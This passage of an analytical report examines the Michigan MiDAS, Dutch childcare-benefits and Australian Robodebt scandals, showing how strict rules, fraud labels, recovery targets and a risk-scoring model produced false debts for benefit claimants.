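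Counts of the people affected are less certain. Carr's figure of 40,000 wrongly accused people matches the number whose cases the agency was still reviewing in early 2017, before it knew how many findings it would reverse. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, by Robert Charette, gives more than 34,000. That is about 85 per cent of the 40,195 computer-only findings, so Charette seems to have counted cases as people. The full review covered 49,910 people, who had about 1.26 findings each on average. If the reversals were spread evenly among them, about 35,000 people had at least one false finding, though the true number could be a fair way above or below that.

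### What investigators changed

The error rate was roughly half as high where an investigator had taken part. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so this comparison does not show that human review prevented half of the mistakes. Officials said in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that these cases had also involved contact with the claimant, which many of the fully automated ones lacked. The lower rate may be due as much to that contact as to an official's judgement. The review covered only findings of fraud, so the figures also leave out anyone whom investigators cleared at the time. Investigators may therefore have stopped many more false accusations than the comparison suggests.

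The comparison does show that involving a person was not enough to prevent errors. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for the mistakes in cases with staff involvement. The agency had by then checked 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding rested on averaged quarterly wages. In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5 per cent it already had relevant information on file that had arrived after the decision. About 13 per cent of the cases checked were reversed for reasons other than averaging. Most of the errors therefore came from a rule about evidence that staff followed, and adding more staff under the same rule would not have prevented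 them.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and said that trained staff would decide every case. But John Philo of the Sugar Law Center said the following year that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically, Michigan Public (2016) reported. The *Cahoo* complaint also alleged that the staff used no more discretion than the software had. CSG had originally proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions to an examiner. However, an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree with the computer.

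### Notices and unanswered calls

Good notices would have exposed many of these mistakes early. In a second audit, in April 2016, the Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The audit also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people MiDAS accused, so they could not appeal in time, as Open Minds reported in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed workers, had told Michigan Public (2015) that he was seeing many people who had received a demand for money but never the decision behind it.

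The auditors found that about 90 per cent of calls to the agency's unemployment line went unanswered during a period in 2014, according to the Michigan House Democrats. The *Cahoo* complaint, also citing the auditors, gives a figure of well over 90 per cent for calls about appeals. People who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

### What the accusation did to claimants

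Many people first learned that the state considered them fraudsters when it took their money. The agency took $5,983.71 from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds between 2014 and 2016, and she said she knew nothing of the findings until she tried to claim again in 2017. She accepted that she should have kept her address up to date. Cahoo admitted that, because she was no longer claiming, she had deleted the agency's emails and not read the letters in her account. These lapses help explain why neither woman replied, but they are not evidence of intent to defraud.

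David Vela's case, which he described to a committee of state legislators, may show that the agency treated a failure to reply as fraud before it had MiDAS. He had drawn benefits in 2009, returned to work in 2010 and moved house in 2011. According to the Michigan AFL-CIO, the agency posted a notice to his online account in 2012 and demanded more than $25,000 when he did not reply. If that date is right, this was a year before MiDAS opened. He learned of the demand when the agency began taking his wages. It took over $4,800 from his pay and tax refunds, and he worked 12 hours a day, six or seven days a week, to cover his bills. A judge eventually ruled for him at a hearing that the agency did not attend.

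Debts of this size did further damage. Bridge Michigan reported on a woman who declared bankruptcy and on an electrician whose wife cried before Christmas when the state demanded $13,000. Carr describes foreclosures, repossessed cars and claimants who still fail credit checks. According to the *Cahoo* complaint, people accused of fraud also lost two protections meant for those in difficulty, a hardship waiver and a free advocate for their appeal. Bankruptcy did not necessarily stop the agency from pursuing a debt. In January 2017 it opposed the cancellation of Cahoo's debt because, it said, she had committed fraud, and about a month later it issued a new decision in her case.

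Refunds made up for only part of this. The agency said in August 2017 that it was returning $20.8 million, but Democrats in the state legislature said that did not cover late fees or court costs. In the partial figures from May, only 13 per cent of reversals led to a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty. Even people who were owed no refund had carried a fraud finding on their record for more than a year. Some also faced criminal charges. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the falsely accused, told Michigan Public that some people had lost their homes and others had pleaded guilty to crimes they did not commit.

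## What part did the algorithm play in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the risk classification model was one of several methods the benefits office used to choose whom to check. An official decided every case, whereas in Michigan software could find someone guilty of fraud overnight without anyone reading the file. Many accounts say that an algorithm accused the Dutch parents, which confuses how the office chose people to check with what it then did to them. The ruinous debts came from two practices that did not depend on the model. Officials cancelled a whole year's benefit over a small fault, and they refused affordable repayment plans to people they considered dishonest or grossly careless.

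### How a €100 shortfall became a debt of €9,984

The Dutch state has paid childcare benefit since 2005 to parents who work or study. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit covers up to 96 per cent of the costs for low-income households and 33.3 per cent for families on high incomes. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. They must also meet conditions such as using a registered provider and working enough hours to justify the childcare they claim.

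In 2009 the benefits office decided that parents who had not paid their whole contribution for a year were entitled to no benefit for that year. It later applied the same rule to administrative faults such as a missing signature. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the first parliamentary inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach and finds that the law did not explicitly require it. Officials had first consulted the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, who considered the strict reading no more than "arguable" and advised that the office could reduce the benefit instead of cancelling it and should judge each case on its merits. Officials chose the strict reading because they believed they were dealing with fraudulent parents, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

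Take a family that qualifies for the 96 per cent rate and whose childcare costs €10,400 a year:

Benefit: 0.96 × €10,400 = €9,984

Personal contribution: €10,400 − €9,984 = €416

The family passes the whole benefit on to its childminder but pays only €316 of its own share, which leaves it €100 short. Since December 2019 the office has based the benefit on the childcare costs that parents have actually paid. This family has paid €10,300, so it is entitled to €9,888 and must repay €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule it would have had to repay all €9,984, or 104 times as much. That rule cost the poorest parents most because they had received the largest benefits. A high-income family with the same costs and the same shortfall would have owed about €3,463.

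A debt of this size was quite possible. The average childcare benefit among the applications the model selected was €9,971 a year, according to the benefits office's January 2024 statistical analysis, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

### The label that ruled out a payment plan

Parents who could not repay at once could spread the debt over 24 equal monthly instalments. This family would pay €416 a month, the same as the contribution it had failed to pay in full over a year. Alternatively, the tax authority could agree to a personal repayment plan, with instalments based on what the family could afford. If the family could spare €50 a month, it would pay €1,200 over two years. The authority would then stop asking for instalments, but for another three years it could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds.

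The authority refused a personal repayment plan if it thought the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*). Parents with this label had to pay the standard instalments, and those who fell behind could have their car seized or their home sold. Collection generally had no end date. Officials sometimes refused to cooperate with debt relief. The House of Representatives found that other organisations treated labelled parents as malicious fraudsters.

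Officials often based a finding of intent on how much a parent owed, when it should have depended on what the parent did. A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling everyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for personal plans. The inquiry could not establish what became of the proposal, but Amnesty International describes the threshold as actual practice. The benefits office later confirmed part of this in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a December 2024 study of how its staff had reviewed applications. The study found that in some periods a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. The family's debt of €9,984 was far above €3,000, although it really owed only €96. The all-or-nothing rule created the large debt, and officials then treated its size as a sign of bad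 faith.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority gave this label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. The government checked a random sample and concluded that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by its current criteria, because officials had not recorded a reason, lacked clear evidence, or had not told the parents the grounds. Officials had therefore rarely established that the people they labelled were dishonest, although this does not prove that 94 per cent of them were honest.

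### Ways into review that did not use the model

The family could have come to the office's attention by several routes, but the rule and the label worked the same way whichever route it was. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister explained how the routes differed (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

| Part of the system | What it did | Who or what chose the cases |
|---|---|---|
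| Risk classification model | Sent applications to staff for manual review | Software, by risk score |
| "High benefit, high risk" | Sent large awards to staff for manual review | A fixed limit on the yearly amount |
| CAF team | Investigated childcare agencies, which led to checks on their customers | Officials, from tips and database searches |
| Fraud register | Recorded suspicions of fraud | An official at the fraud desk |
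| Watch list | Sent all of a person's later applications and changes to manual review | A member of the fraud team |

The tax authority set up the CAF team (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*, or "combined team for tackling facilitators") in the summer of 2013 to pursue people who organised large-scale fraud. When a childcare agency came under suspicion, the benefits office could review every parent who used it. In some cases the office stopped everyone's payments before looking at any family's file. The House of Representatives found that top officials knew this would hurt innocent parents. In 2015 they recorded it as a "dilemma", assuming without supporting figures that 80 per cent of the parents were in the wrong and 20 per cent were not.

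The best-known investigation was CAF 11. Investigators and prosecutors concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare agency, but the benefits office kept treating the agency's customers as potential fraudsters. Parents who left out even one document could have to repay several years of benefit. The government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents by 24 December 2019.

The Ministry of Social Affairs used parents in a similar way. In late 2013 it began a project to force poor-quality childminder agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefit of customers whose records contained errors, to cut off the agencies' income. The proposal called these customers "parents committing fraud". It also stated that most agencies had inaccuracies in their contracts or timesheets, so a parent could easily have been put in this category because of an agency's bad paperwork.

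A member of staff chose by hand which of the suspicions reaching the fraud desk went into the fraud register (FSV). Staff also put about half of the people on the register on a watch list, and the State Secretary for Finance could not explain why they chose some people and not others. For a long time, staff manually reviewed each new application or change from everyone on the watch list. The register had no automatic link to the model, and being selected by the model did not automatically put anyone on the register.

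### What the model did each month

The benefits office ran the model every month, just before it paid out rent and childcare benefits. Its *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, from April 2022, explains that the software read the draft decisions and estimated the risk that each contained an error. The office sent the decisions with the highest scores to its staff. It left out applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked, and those with an objection pending.

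Suppose the family asks for more hours of childcare in January and its application receives one of the highest scores. An official requests documents, including proof of payment for the previous year, and discovers the missing €100. According to the January 2024 data analysis, people who already received a benefit and had asked for a change continued to get the old amount during the review. New applicants received nothing until an official had finished the review. Amnesty International writes that selection by the model immediately suspended a parent's benefit, but that was true only of new applicants.

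The number of people selected depended on how many reviews the staff could handle. Scores only ranked each month's applications against each other, so the office would have selected just as many people even if everyone had become more careful. According to Amnesty International, citing the Dutch data protection authority, the officials who then decided on entitlement did not know why an application had scored highly. So they could not use the score to narrow their search to a likely error. Some asked for a few documents, while others demanded complete evidence over a longer period.

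Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators based on their experience of earlier cases. For rent benefit, one indicator was whether the stated rent was divisible by ten. Real rents often include odd cents, so a round number may mean that the applicant guessed instead of checking the contract. The stated rent was divisible by ten in 42 per cent of selected applications and 6 per cent of all applications. Staff also included whether the applicant was Dutch, which the data protection authority later judged discriminatory.

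The model then calculated a weight for each indicator, and recalculated the weights as staff added new examples of correct and incorrect applications. It also combined indicators. For example, two people registered at an address could be a single parent and a child, or two adults with no child there, which is unusual for someone claiming childcare benefit. The model told these cases apart by considering the number of residents together with the number of children. Because the weights changed and depended on each other, the benefits office says it cannot work out how much any one indicator added to a score.

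### How harsh decisions became training examples

A model of this kind can only find what its training examples represent. When the office built its model in 2013, staff trained it on cases they had checked and corrected, which came from the fraud register's predecessor. The model's official purpose was to find applications with errors, deliberate or not, but its first examples came from a collection of suspected fraud. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry concluded that the office confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud when it used the model.

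Later examples came from the conclusions that staff reached in manual reviews, including reviews of people on the watch list. Until October 2019 those staff applied the rules strictly. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën explained that they marked the whole application as unjustified if a small part of the contribution was missing. The family that was €100 short would therefore have counted as an incorrect application, just like someone who had invented the childcare. The model could not learn that one of these mattered far more than the other, because staff had marked both the same way.

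The model learned to look for applications likely to fail a strict review, but failing could have little to do with whether the parents were entitled to the benefit. In the model's childcare cases from 2014 to 2019, staff sent 18,306 requests for documents and received no evidence in reply to 7,946. Some of those parents may have had something to hide, while others may have been ill, moved house or not understood the letter.

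Suppose two groups of parents are overpaid equally often, but one group loses receipts or misses letters more often. Officials reject that group's applications more often, so the model gives similar applications higher scores. Officials then check more of them, find more faults and add more examples for the model to learn from. The watch list would have strengthened this effect, since staff repeatedly reviewed the people on it. Nobody has measured how much this changed the model, and it may no longer be possible to do so, because the records for 2013 are incomplete and the office cannot retrieve the indicator scores for 2014.

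The same problem affects any test of the model's accuracy. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in more than 60 per cent of the applications the model selected, but they did so under the rule that had produced the examples. Some of those decisions were certainly right. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) gave the example of a claim for rent benefit on a type of home that does not qualify. The office's 2022 analysis recommended random samples and control groups for future models, which would show how often errors occur among people the software does not select.

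### How many victims had the model selected?

The model appears to have selected only a minority of the recognised victims, which suggests that the algorithm did not cause the scandal. The January 2024 data analysis counted 80,009 people whom the model had sent to manual review from 2014 to 2019, and 5,439 of them, or 7 per cent, had since been recognised as victims. That October, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2024) reported 37,700 recognised victims in all. Those 5,439 people were about 14 per cent of that total. The share was probably somewhat higher in January, when fewer parents had been recognised.

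The total has continued to grow. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 applicants as victims, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation. It had assessed almost all applicants, though about 2,500 objections concerned whether a parent was a victim. There is no newer count of how many parents the model had selected.

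Similarly, only 2,546 of the 25,000 to 35,000 people with the "intent or gross negligence" label received it after a review that the model had triggered. That is between 7 and 10 per cent, although the 35,000 figure also includes 2012 and 2013.

Selection by the model still put parents at risk. Of the 20,022 people it selected over childcare benefit, 4,451 (22 per cent) were later recognised as victims under the compensation scheme for that benefit. Three quarters of all the people the model selected were applying for rent benefit, and under 2 per cent of them were recognised as victims. That low share mostly reflects what the scheme covers, so it does not show that the model did little harm to tenants.

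The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Parents could qualify by showing that the office had stopped their benefit without assessing them individually, and for some parents the office could not prove that it had ever sent a letter. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) rejected the report because records of posted letters do not show whether or how a parent replied. He also said that nobody could count the parents in this position without reassessing everyone. Even if NRC were right and the model had selected none of those 20,000, the 5,439 would make up less than a quarter of the remaining victims.

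The overlap also does not prove that the model caused those parents' problems. The model may have selected someone in 2018 whom the office had already driven into debt in 2012. When the model began, the all-or-nothing rule was four years old, and the office was already stopping benefits for whole groups of parents at suspected childcare agencies. In the De Appelbloesem case, officials advised the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, to make parents repay everything after a court ruling in December 2012. Weekers had at first wanted them to pay only their missing contributions, but he agreed.

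The count may leave out some of the model's influence, because staff sometimes attached its scores to other investigations. The accountancy firm PwC studied this practice for the government. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën reported that the scores helped to trigger a handful of group investigations by the benefits office's own teams, which the office also called CAF cases. In one of them, officials examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15. In two others, which covered 130 people, the scores were among the criteria for a sample. The scores also helped to put 107 addresses forward for joint inspections with other agencies, and benefits changed at 11 of them. PwC could not trace every time staff shared scores informally, but the known cases involve far too few people to account for most of the scandal.

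### Did staff treat the people it selected more harshly?

The model could also have done harm by influencing the officials. An official who knows that software has rated an application high risk may ask for more evidence and believe less of it. The December 2024 study compared reviews of applications the model had selected with reviews that began in other ways.

For each of the two benefits, staff examined 600 applications that the model had selected for review and 600 that had been selected in another way. Each group of 600 contained 100 applications from recognised victims and 100 with each of five outcomes, which ranged from a stopped benefit to an increased one. The comparison group for childcare benefit came from the "high benefit, high risk" procedure, and the one for rent benefit consisted of people whom an official had marked for further checks. The staff had not worked on the model's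 cases and recorded only what their colleagues had done. Two outside professors, one of them a statistician, oversaw the design and results.

The clearest difference was in the reminder letters. If a parent did not send all the requested evidence, the law required the office to send a reminder and wait for the deadline to pass before stopping the benefit.

| Childcare benefit | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
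|---|---|---|
| Requests for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Reminder sent | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Telephone contact | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Marked for manual review of later changes | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| On the fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |

Parents selected by the model were more than four times as likely to get a reminder, but two thirds of those who should have had one did not. In some procedures the office sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time, which was unlawful. Officials did mark more of the parents selected by the model for manual review of later changes, but this led to another demand for evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases. The study concluded that there was no sign of parents being treated more harshly after the model selected them.

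That conclusion is narrow. The rent comparison failed because officials had usually checked those people recently and asked only 12 of the 600 for documents. The study did not compare fines or the "intent or gross negligence" label, which could do the most lasting damage. It also did not assess whether the model was right to select someone or whether the official's decision was fair.

The researchers also deliberately sampled equal numbers of cases with each outcome, so the study can compare how officials reached a given outcome but cannot show whether the model's cases ended in a stopped benefit more often than the others. Excluding the 100 parents chosen because they were recognised victims, the sample included 146 recognised victims among 500 parents selected by the model and 145 among 500 selected for a high benefit. The similar counts suggest that a simple limit on the benefit amount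 put parents at much the same risk as a learning model did, but because of the sampling, they do not give the rates among everyone reviewed.

### Amnesty's case against the model

Amnesty International published the best-known criticism of the model in October 2021, arguing that the system amounted to racial profiling, that its workings were hidden from both officials and parents, and that nobody had assessed the risks to human rights beforehand. The benefits office said it used the model to look for inaccuracies, but Amnesty regarded this as fraud monitoring because the office's policy documents described such checks as a way to catch errors and abuse early.

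Amnesty called the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal and said that not all the harm came from the discrimination it described. Accounts that blame the algorithm for everything go further than Amnesty did. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry's terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so its limited coverage of the model doesn't show that the model was unimportant.

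The December 2024 study does not refute Amnesty's criticism either, because Amnesty objected mainly to how the office chose people for review, while the study examined how officials treated them afterwards. If officials treat everyone they review equally harshly but review some groups more often, those groups suffer more. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën conceded this in 2021, writing that people with the highest scores were more likely to face a large correction because staff applied the rules too strictly.

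Without the model, the benefits office would probably still have reviewed as many applications as its staff could handle. It might, for example, have picked more of the applications for the largest benefits, and different parents would then have lost a year's benefits over a missing payment. If the office had kept the model but dropped the all-or-nothing rule, the family in the example would have owed €96. The family might still have waited longer than its neighbours for a decision, and parents without Dutch nationality would still have been more likely to face that wait.

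## How did the aim of preventing abuse change what the systems were built to do?

The three systems mostly did what their designers intended, apart from faults such as MiDAS's inability to read scanned documents. People chose the rules under which Robodebt averaged incomes, MiDAS treated a failure to reply as fraud, and Dutch officials cancelled a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. To explain the harm, we therefore have to explain why they chose those rules.

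One possible explanation is that the institutions feared being exploited. In this explanation, officials and politicians believed that claimants were cheating on a large scale, so they noticed missed fraud but not false accusations. They therefore judged staff and software by money recovered or cases found, instead of by whether each person received the correct payment. These three steps need separate testing, because a government can worry about fraud and still measure its agencies' work sensibly.

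### Did officials fear being exploited?

The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands. In November 2010, soon after Henk Kamp became social affairs minister, the ministry's head of enforcement, Rob Krug, told him that between 90 and 97 per cent of people on the main benefits were following the rules on declaring earnings. Krug's figures put undeclared cash work at 5.8 per cent for unemployment benefit and 2.9 per cent for social assistance. Kamp thought the true figure was at least 10 per cent, according to notes of the meeting obtained by the House of Representatives. He testified in 2023 that the official numbers conflicted with what people in the country believed. His doubts had some basis, since cash work is hard to measure. An association of welfare investigators also thought they could find €500 million to €1 billion of social assistance fraud a year, though Krug replied that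 people whose job is to look for fraud see it everywhere.

The ministry's previous enforcement programme had promised clearer information and simpler forms for people who did not know the rules or could not follow them, and punishment for people who deliberately broke them. Officials rewrote the next programme in under two months to put more emphasis on punishment, without taking time to examine the effects on claimants.

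Childcare and rent benefits, which the tax authority paid, came under similar suspicion in April 2013. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws, citing a confidential police document, reported that Bulgarians had used false addresses in the Netherlands to claim benefits on a large scale. The system was vulnerable to such fraud because parliament had pressed the tax authority from the start to pay quickly, and the authority had put prompt payment ahead of checks.

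Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, sent parliament nine countermeasures on 10 May. In a debate four days later, MPs from left to right accused him of playing the problem down, and a motion of no confidence narrowly failed. When De Groot, a Labour MP, pointed out that benefit fraud had come to €95 million since 2006, a modest sum compared with other tax fraud, colleagues attacked him. The Bulgarian affair turned out to involve about €4 million. Weekers later told the Dutch House of Representatives that the pressure had left no room for nuance.

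Known fraud is a minimum, and De Groot himself warned that it could grow quickly, but the reaction was still out of proportion to the known loss. The reaction also suggests a slightly different fear from the one in the thesis. Weekers had more to fear from parliament and the press than from the fraudsters, because he could lose his job over a missed fraud. Reports of the tax authority's mistakes against benefit recipients had appeared since 2007 but drew little attention. The Dutch House of Representatives blamed both its own members and journalists for "one-dimensional narratives" about fraud.

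The other two cases offer less evidence of fear. In Australia, Scott Morrison spoke of being a "welfare cop", but politicians can talk that way because it is popular, whether or not they are afraid. In Michigan, the pressure came from auditors outside the unemployment agency, who were worried about measurable losses. Bridge Michigan reported that they told the agency its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud, which may have cost it between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years.

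### How honest mistakes came to count as fraud

Officials who expect a lot of fraud will find it if their definition is loose enough. In 2010 the parties forming a new Dutch government agreed to save €180 million a year by fighting benefit fraud. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, which costs parties' plans, had first produced this figure for the PVV, a right-wing party that went on to support the government. It did so "under some pressure", according to a civil servant's email. The bureau assumed that the state would stop each fraudster's benefit for three months, worth €3,200 on average:

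(29,180 + 27,000) × €3,200 ≈ €180 million

The Dutch House of Representatives found that the 29,180 were social assistance cases in which someone had failed to supply correct information on time, and that the 27,000 were rule violations in unemployment, sickness and disability insurance. Neither count separated fraud from mistakes. The government dropped the three-month suspension that the bureau had used to calculate the target, but kept the target despite warnings.

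The resulting law, known as the Fraud Act, took effect in 2013. It covered social security, including unemployment benefit, but not childcare benefit. The government defined fraud as any culpable failure to report information that led to an overpayment. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, objected that fraud means deceit and implies intent. The cabinet replied that fraud was a social concept, not a legal one, and kept its definition. The standard fine rose from 10 to 100 per cent of the overpayment. The UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefit, imposed 26,100 fines in 2010 and 50,000 in 2014 for failures to report information.

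The national ombudsman described how this affected a woman who had started work as a pedicurist with the UWV's support. Her husband said that the agency's online form accepted only whole hours, although some of her appointments lasted ten minutes. When she called, the agency told her to add up her hours and divide them by the number of days. She did this for about eighteen months, and the UWV then fined her €6,000 for reporting her hours incorrectly.

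The all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefit was older. It goes back to a memo that an official wrote in December 2009, arguing partly from a dictionary and partly from arithmetic. Take a family that qualifies for 96 per cent of €10,400 in childcare costs, and whose childminder lets them off their own 4 per cent. Their real costs are then only €9,984, so the benefit should be 96 per cent of that smaller sum. But the childminder waives the family's share of the smaller sum too, and the costs shrink again. After *n* rounds the benefit is:

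€10,400 × 0.96ⁿ

After 149 rounds it falls below €24, the smallest amount the office paid out, and the family gets nothing.

This reasoning fails for a family that pays part of its share. The family in the earlier example paid €316 of the €416 it owed. By the same arithmetic, its costs would be €7,900, because 4 per cent of €7,900 is €316. It would keep a benefit of €7,584 and repay €2,400. But the memo concluded that parents who did not pay the full cost were entitled to nothing, so the office would have demanded back all €9,984.

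The Bulgarian affair cannot have caused the rule, because officials adopted it in 2009, before the affair. But those officials already believed they were dealing with fraudulent parents, so the rule may reflect an earlier form of the same suspicion.

### Harm that officials saw but did not count

The claim that officials could not see the people they harmed is the weakest part of the thesis. In October 2012 officials warned Weekers that a large group of parents in the De Appelbloesem case might have to repay once or twice their annual salary. The Dutch House of Representatives found that Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, held up the recoveries until June 2013 while he tried to persuade the social affairs ministry to change its position. The press reports of wrong debts in Australia and the backlog of appeals in Michigan were also hard to miss.

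Officials did not have to report a figure for this harm to anybody. Missed fraud did have such figures, including the Michigan auditors' estimate and the €180 million target. In December 2012 Sadet Karabulut, a Socialist MP, proposed a motion asking the Dutch government to calculate the costs and benefits of its enforcement policy, noting that nobody knew the exact extent of benefit fraud. Parliament rejected it. The second step of the thesis therefore holds only in a weaker form. Officials often knew about false accusations, but these did not affect how anyone judged their work, and more warnings would not have been enough to change that.

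### Enforcement that had to pay for itself

The government could have responded to fear of fraud without setting recovery targets. In 2011 Weekers had proposed making the benefits system harder to defraud, but other ministers did not want to reopen its design. The government chose a cheaper course in June 2013, weeks after the no-confidence vote, when budget inspectors at the finance ministry asked the benefits office to bring in extra money by fighting fraud.

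The result was a "business case", a plan to finance enforcement from the savings it was supposed to produce. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the ministries responsible for childcare and rent benefit each gave up €16.5 million a year. Of the total, €25 million went to the benefits office and €8 million to the population register and related services. The benefits office hired about 100 people and set up four new teams. The ministries expected to recover their money through benefits that the office did not pay out, and the office had to report its results to them.

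The business case gave the existing risk classification model a new role, supplying cases to teams that had to earn back their own cost. The Belastingdienst's *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (2017), an internal review by the Dutch tax authority, dates the model's introduction to April 2013, the month of the RTL report. Staff had presumably been developing it before the scandal broke.

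Those teams found hardly any fraud, according to Monique van de Bospoort, a manager responsible for them from 2016 to 2019. They covered their costs by correcting ordinary errors, but the office still called the plan the "fraud business case". The Belastingdienst review also focused mainly on the teams' yield. It concluded that the office's checks prioritized quantity and that workload pressure had made them less thorough. It did not try to measure their effects because there was too little information.

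In September 2018 the office was on course to miss its €25 million target. Managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on awards above €20,000, because each correction to an award that large was worth more. Awards of that size went to families on low incomes. To carry out 1,000 of the checks, managers moved staff from the department that handled objections, and in December the office postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks. The delay also pushed the reversal of wrong decisions into the following year, which improved the result for 2018. Van de Bospoort told the Dutch House of Representatives that the managers had wanted to get rid of the target and thought this would be easier to discuss if they had met it.

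The target clearly changed what staff did, but there is less evidence that it changed the software. When managers needed money quickly, they used a simple limit on the size of an award rather than the model.

### When a false debt counts as success

A misspecified objective is a goal that people can meet without achieving what they wanted. A benefits agency is supposed to pay everyone the right amount. The value of the debts it raises is easier to measure, but that total rises whether or not the debts are real. Deanna Amato's case counted as a success by that measure because the department raised a debt of $3,215.38 against her, even though it had underpaid her by $485.16 overall.

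| Case | What officials counted | How it could rise without more correct payments |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Benefits withheld, with a target of €25 million a year | A small fault cancelled a whole award |
| Australia | Savings in the federal budget | Averaging produced debts that nobody owed |
| Michigan | Overpayments recovered | Rules treated silence as fraud and added penalties |

The Dutch measure also rewarded harsh decisions. If the office could count the full reduction in each award as a saving, correcting the claim of the family that was €100 short would have saved €96, and cancelling it would have saved €9,984. The office would have needed about 260,000 such corrections to reach €25 million, but only about 2,500 such cancellations.

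Preventing errors, meanwhile, made results look worse. The finance ministry acknowledged in 2020 that the measured yield fell as the office stopped more wrong applications at the start. The UWV also had a business case, with an expected net return of €43 million. When it began to take changes in income automatically from a central register, claimants could in principle no longer misreport their earnings, and the agency found it harder to reach its target. The Donner committee, which advised the Dutch government on the benefits system, compared such funding to letting an official top up his salary with the fines he imposes. The Dutch House of Representatives noted that the committee called the effect on an institution "moral corruption".

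The Australian government had hoped to save $1.7 billion, mostly through Robodebt. According to Carney, it eventually had to refund or cancel $1.751 billion, about $2,200 for each of the 794,000 debts. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the second includes debts people had never paid and leaves out the cost of running the scheme. The Robodebt Royal Commission also counted administration, expert help, inquiries and the class action among the costs, and described the projected savings as unreal. A false debt looks like a saving until someone successfully disputes it, so the estimates could go uncorrected for as long as recipients found debts hard to disprove.

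Michigan's results looked good at first too. Bridge Michigan reported that the state recovered $63 million in overpayments in its first quarter using MiDAS, up from $31 million the quarter before. Some of the increase probably came from the search through six years of old claims, which the agency could do only once. Penalties gave the agency a further incentive to classify overpayments as fraud. It could demand only $1,000 for an honest overpayment of $1,000, but $5,000 if it called the overpayment fraud.

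MiDAS did not solve the problem of incorrect payments. In 2019 Michigan had the highest rate of improper unemployment payments in the country, at 41 per cent. Steve Gray, who had represented unemployed workers as a lawyer before becoming the agency's director that year, said that MiDAS seemed designed to prevent overpayments, with less priority on paying eligible people. A complete objective would have included paying them, and would have counted each false accusation against the system as well as each missed fraud.

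### Money, contempt, obedience or illegality?

A shortage of money would explain much of this even if nobody had feared abuse. Mark Rutte, who became Dutch prime minister in 2010, testified that €51 billion in budget cuts had dominated the coalition talks and that fraud was not a major topic. When a court ruled in 2014 that fines under the Fraud Act had to be proportionate, the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, decided against revising all the earlier fines, partly because doing so would leave a hole in the budget. Michigan was deep in debt when it invited bids for its new system. Its stated priority was to "reduce the costs of operations", and in 2013 it cut more than 500 agency jobs, according to Bridge Michigan.

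Some Dutch choices, though, made little sense as ways to save money. Rutte's party, the VVD, promised in its 2010 manifesto to recover wrongly paid benefits to the last cent, with no minimum amount. The Fraud Act imposed a fine of €150 even when the state had lost nothing. The Belastingdienst review found that the CAF team's investigations of childcare agencies and their customers had only a marginal yield, and that nobody had measured other results, such as deterrence and "political and media attention". Officials who cared only about money would have had good reason to cut these investigations back, but officials who feared being cheated, or being seen to be cheated, had a reason to continue. This evidence favours fear over saving money as the motive, but does not prove it, because a costly investigation or a fine for a harmless mistake may save money later by deterring others.

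The same test can't be applied to the other two cases. Australia seized tax refunds for debts as small as $20, but the process was largely automatic, so even an agency interested only in savings might have allowed it. In Michigan, every uncollected overpayment was both a loss of money and a sign that someone might have cheated the state, and the records do not show which mattered more.

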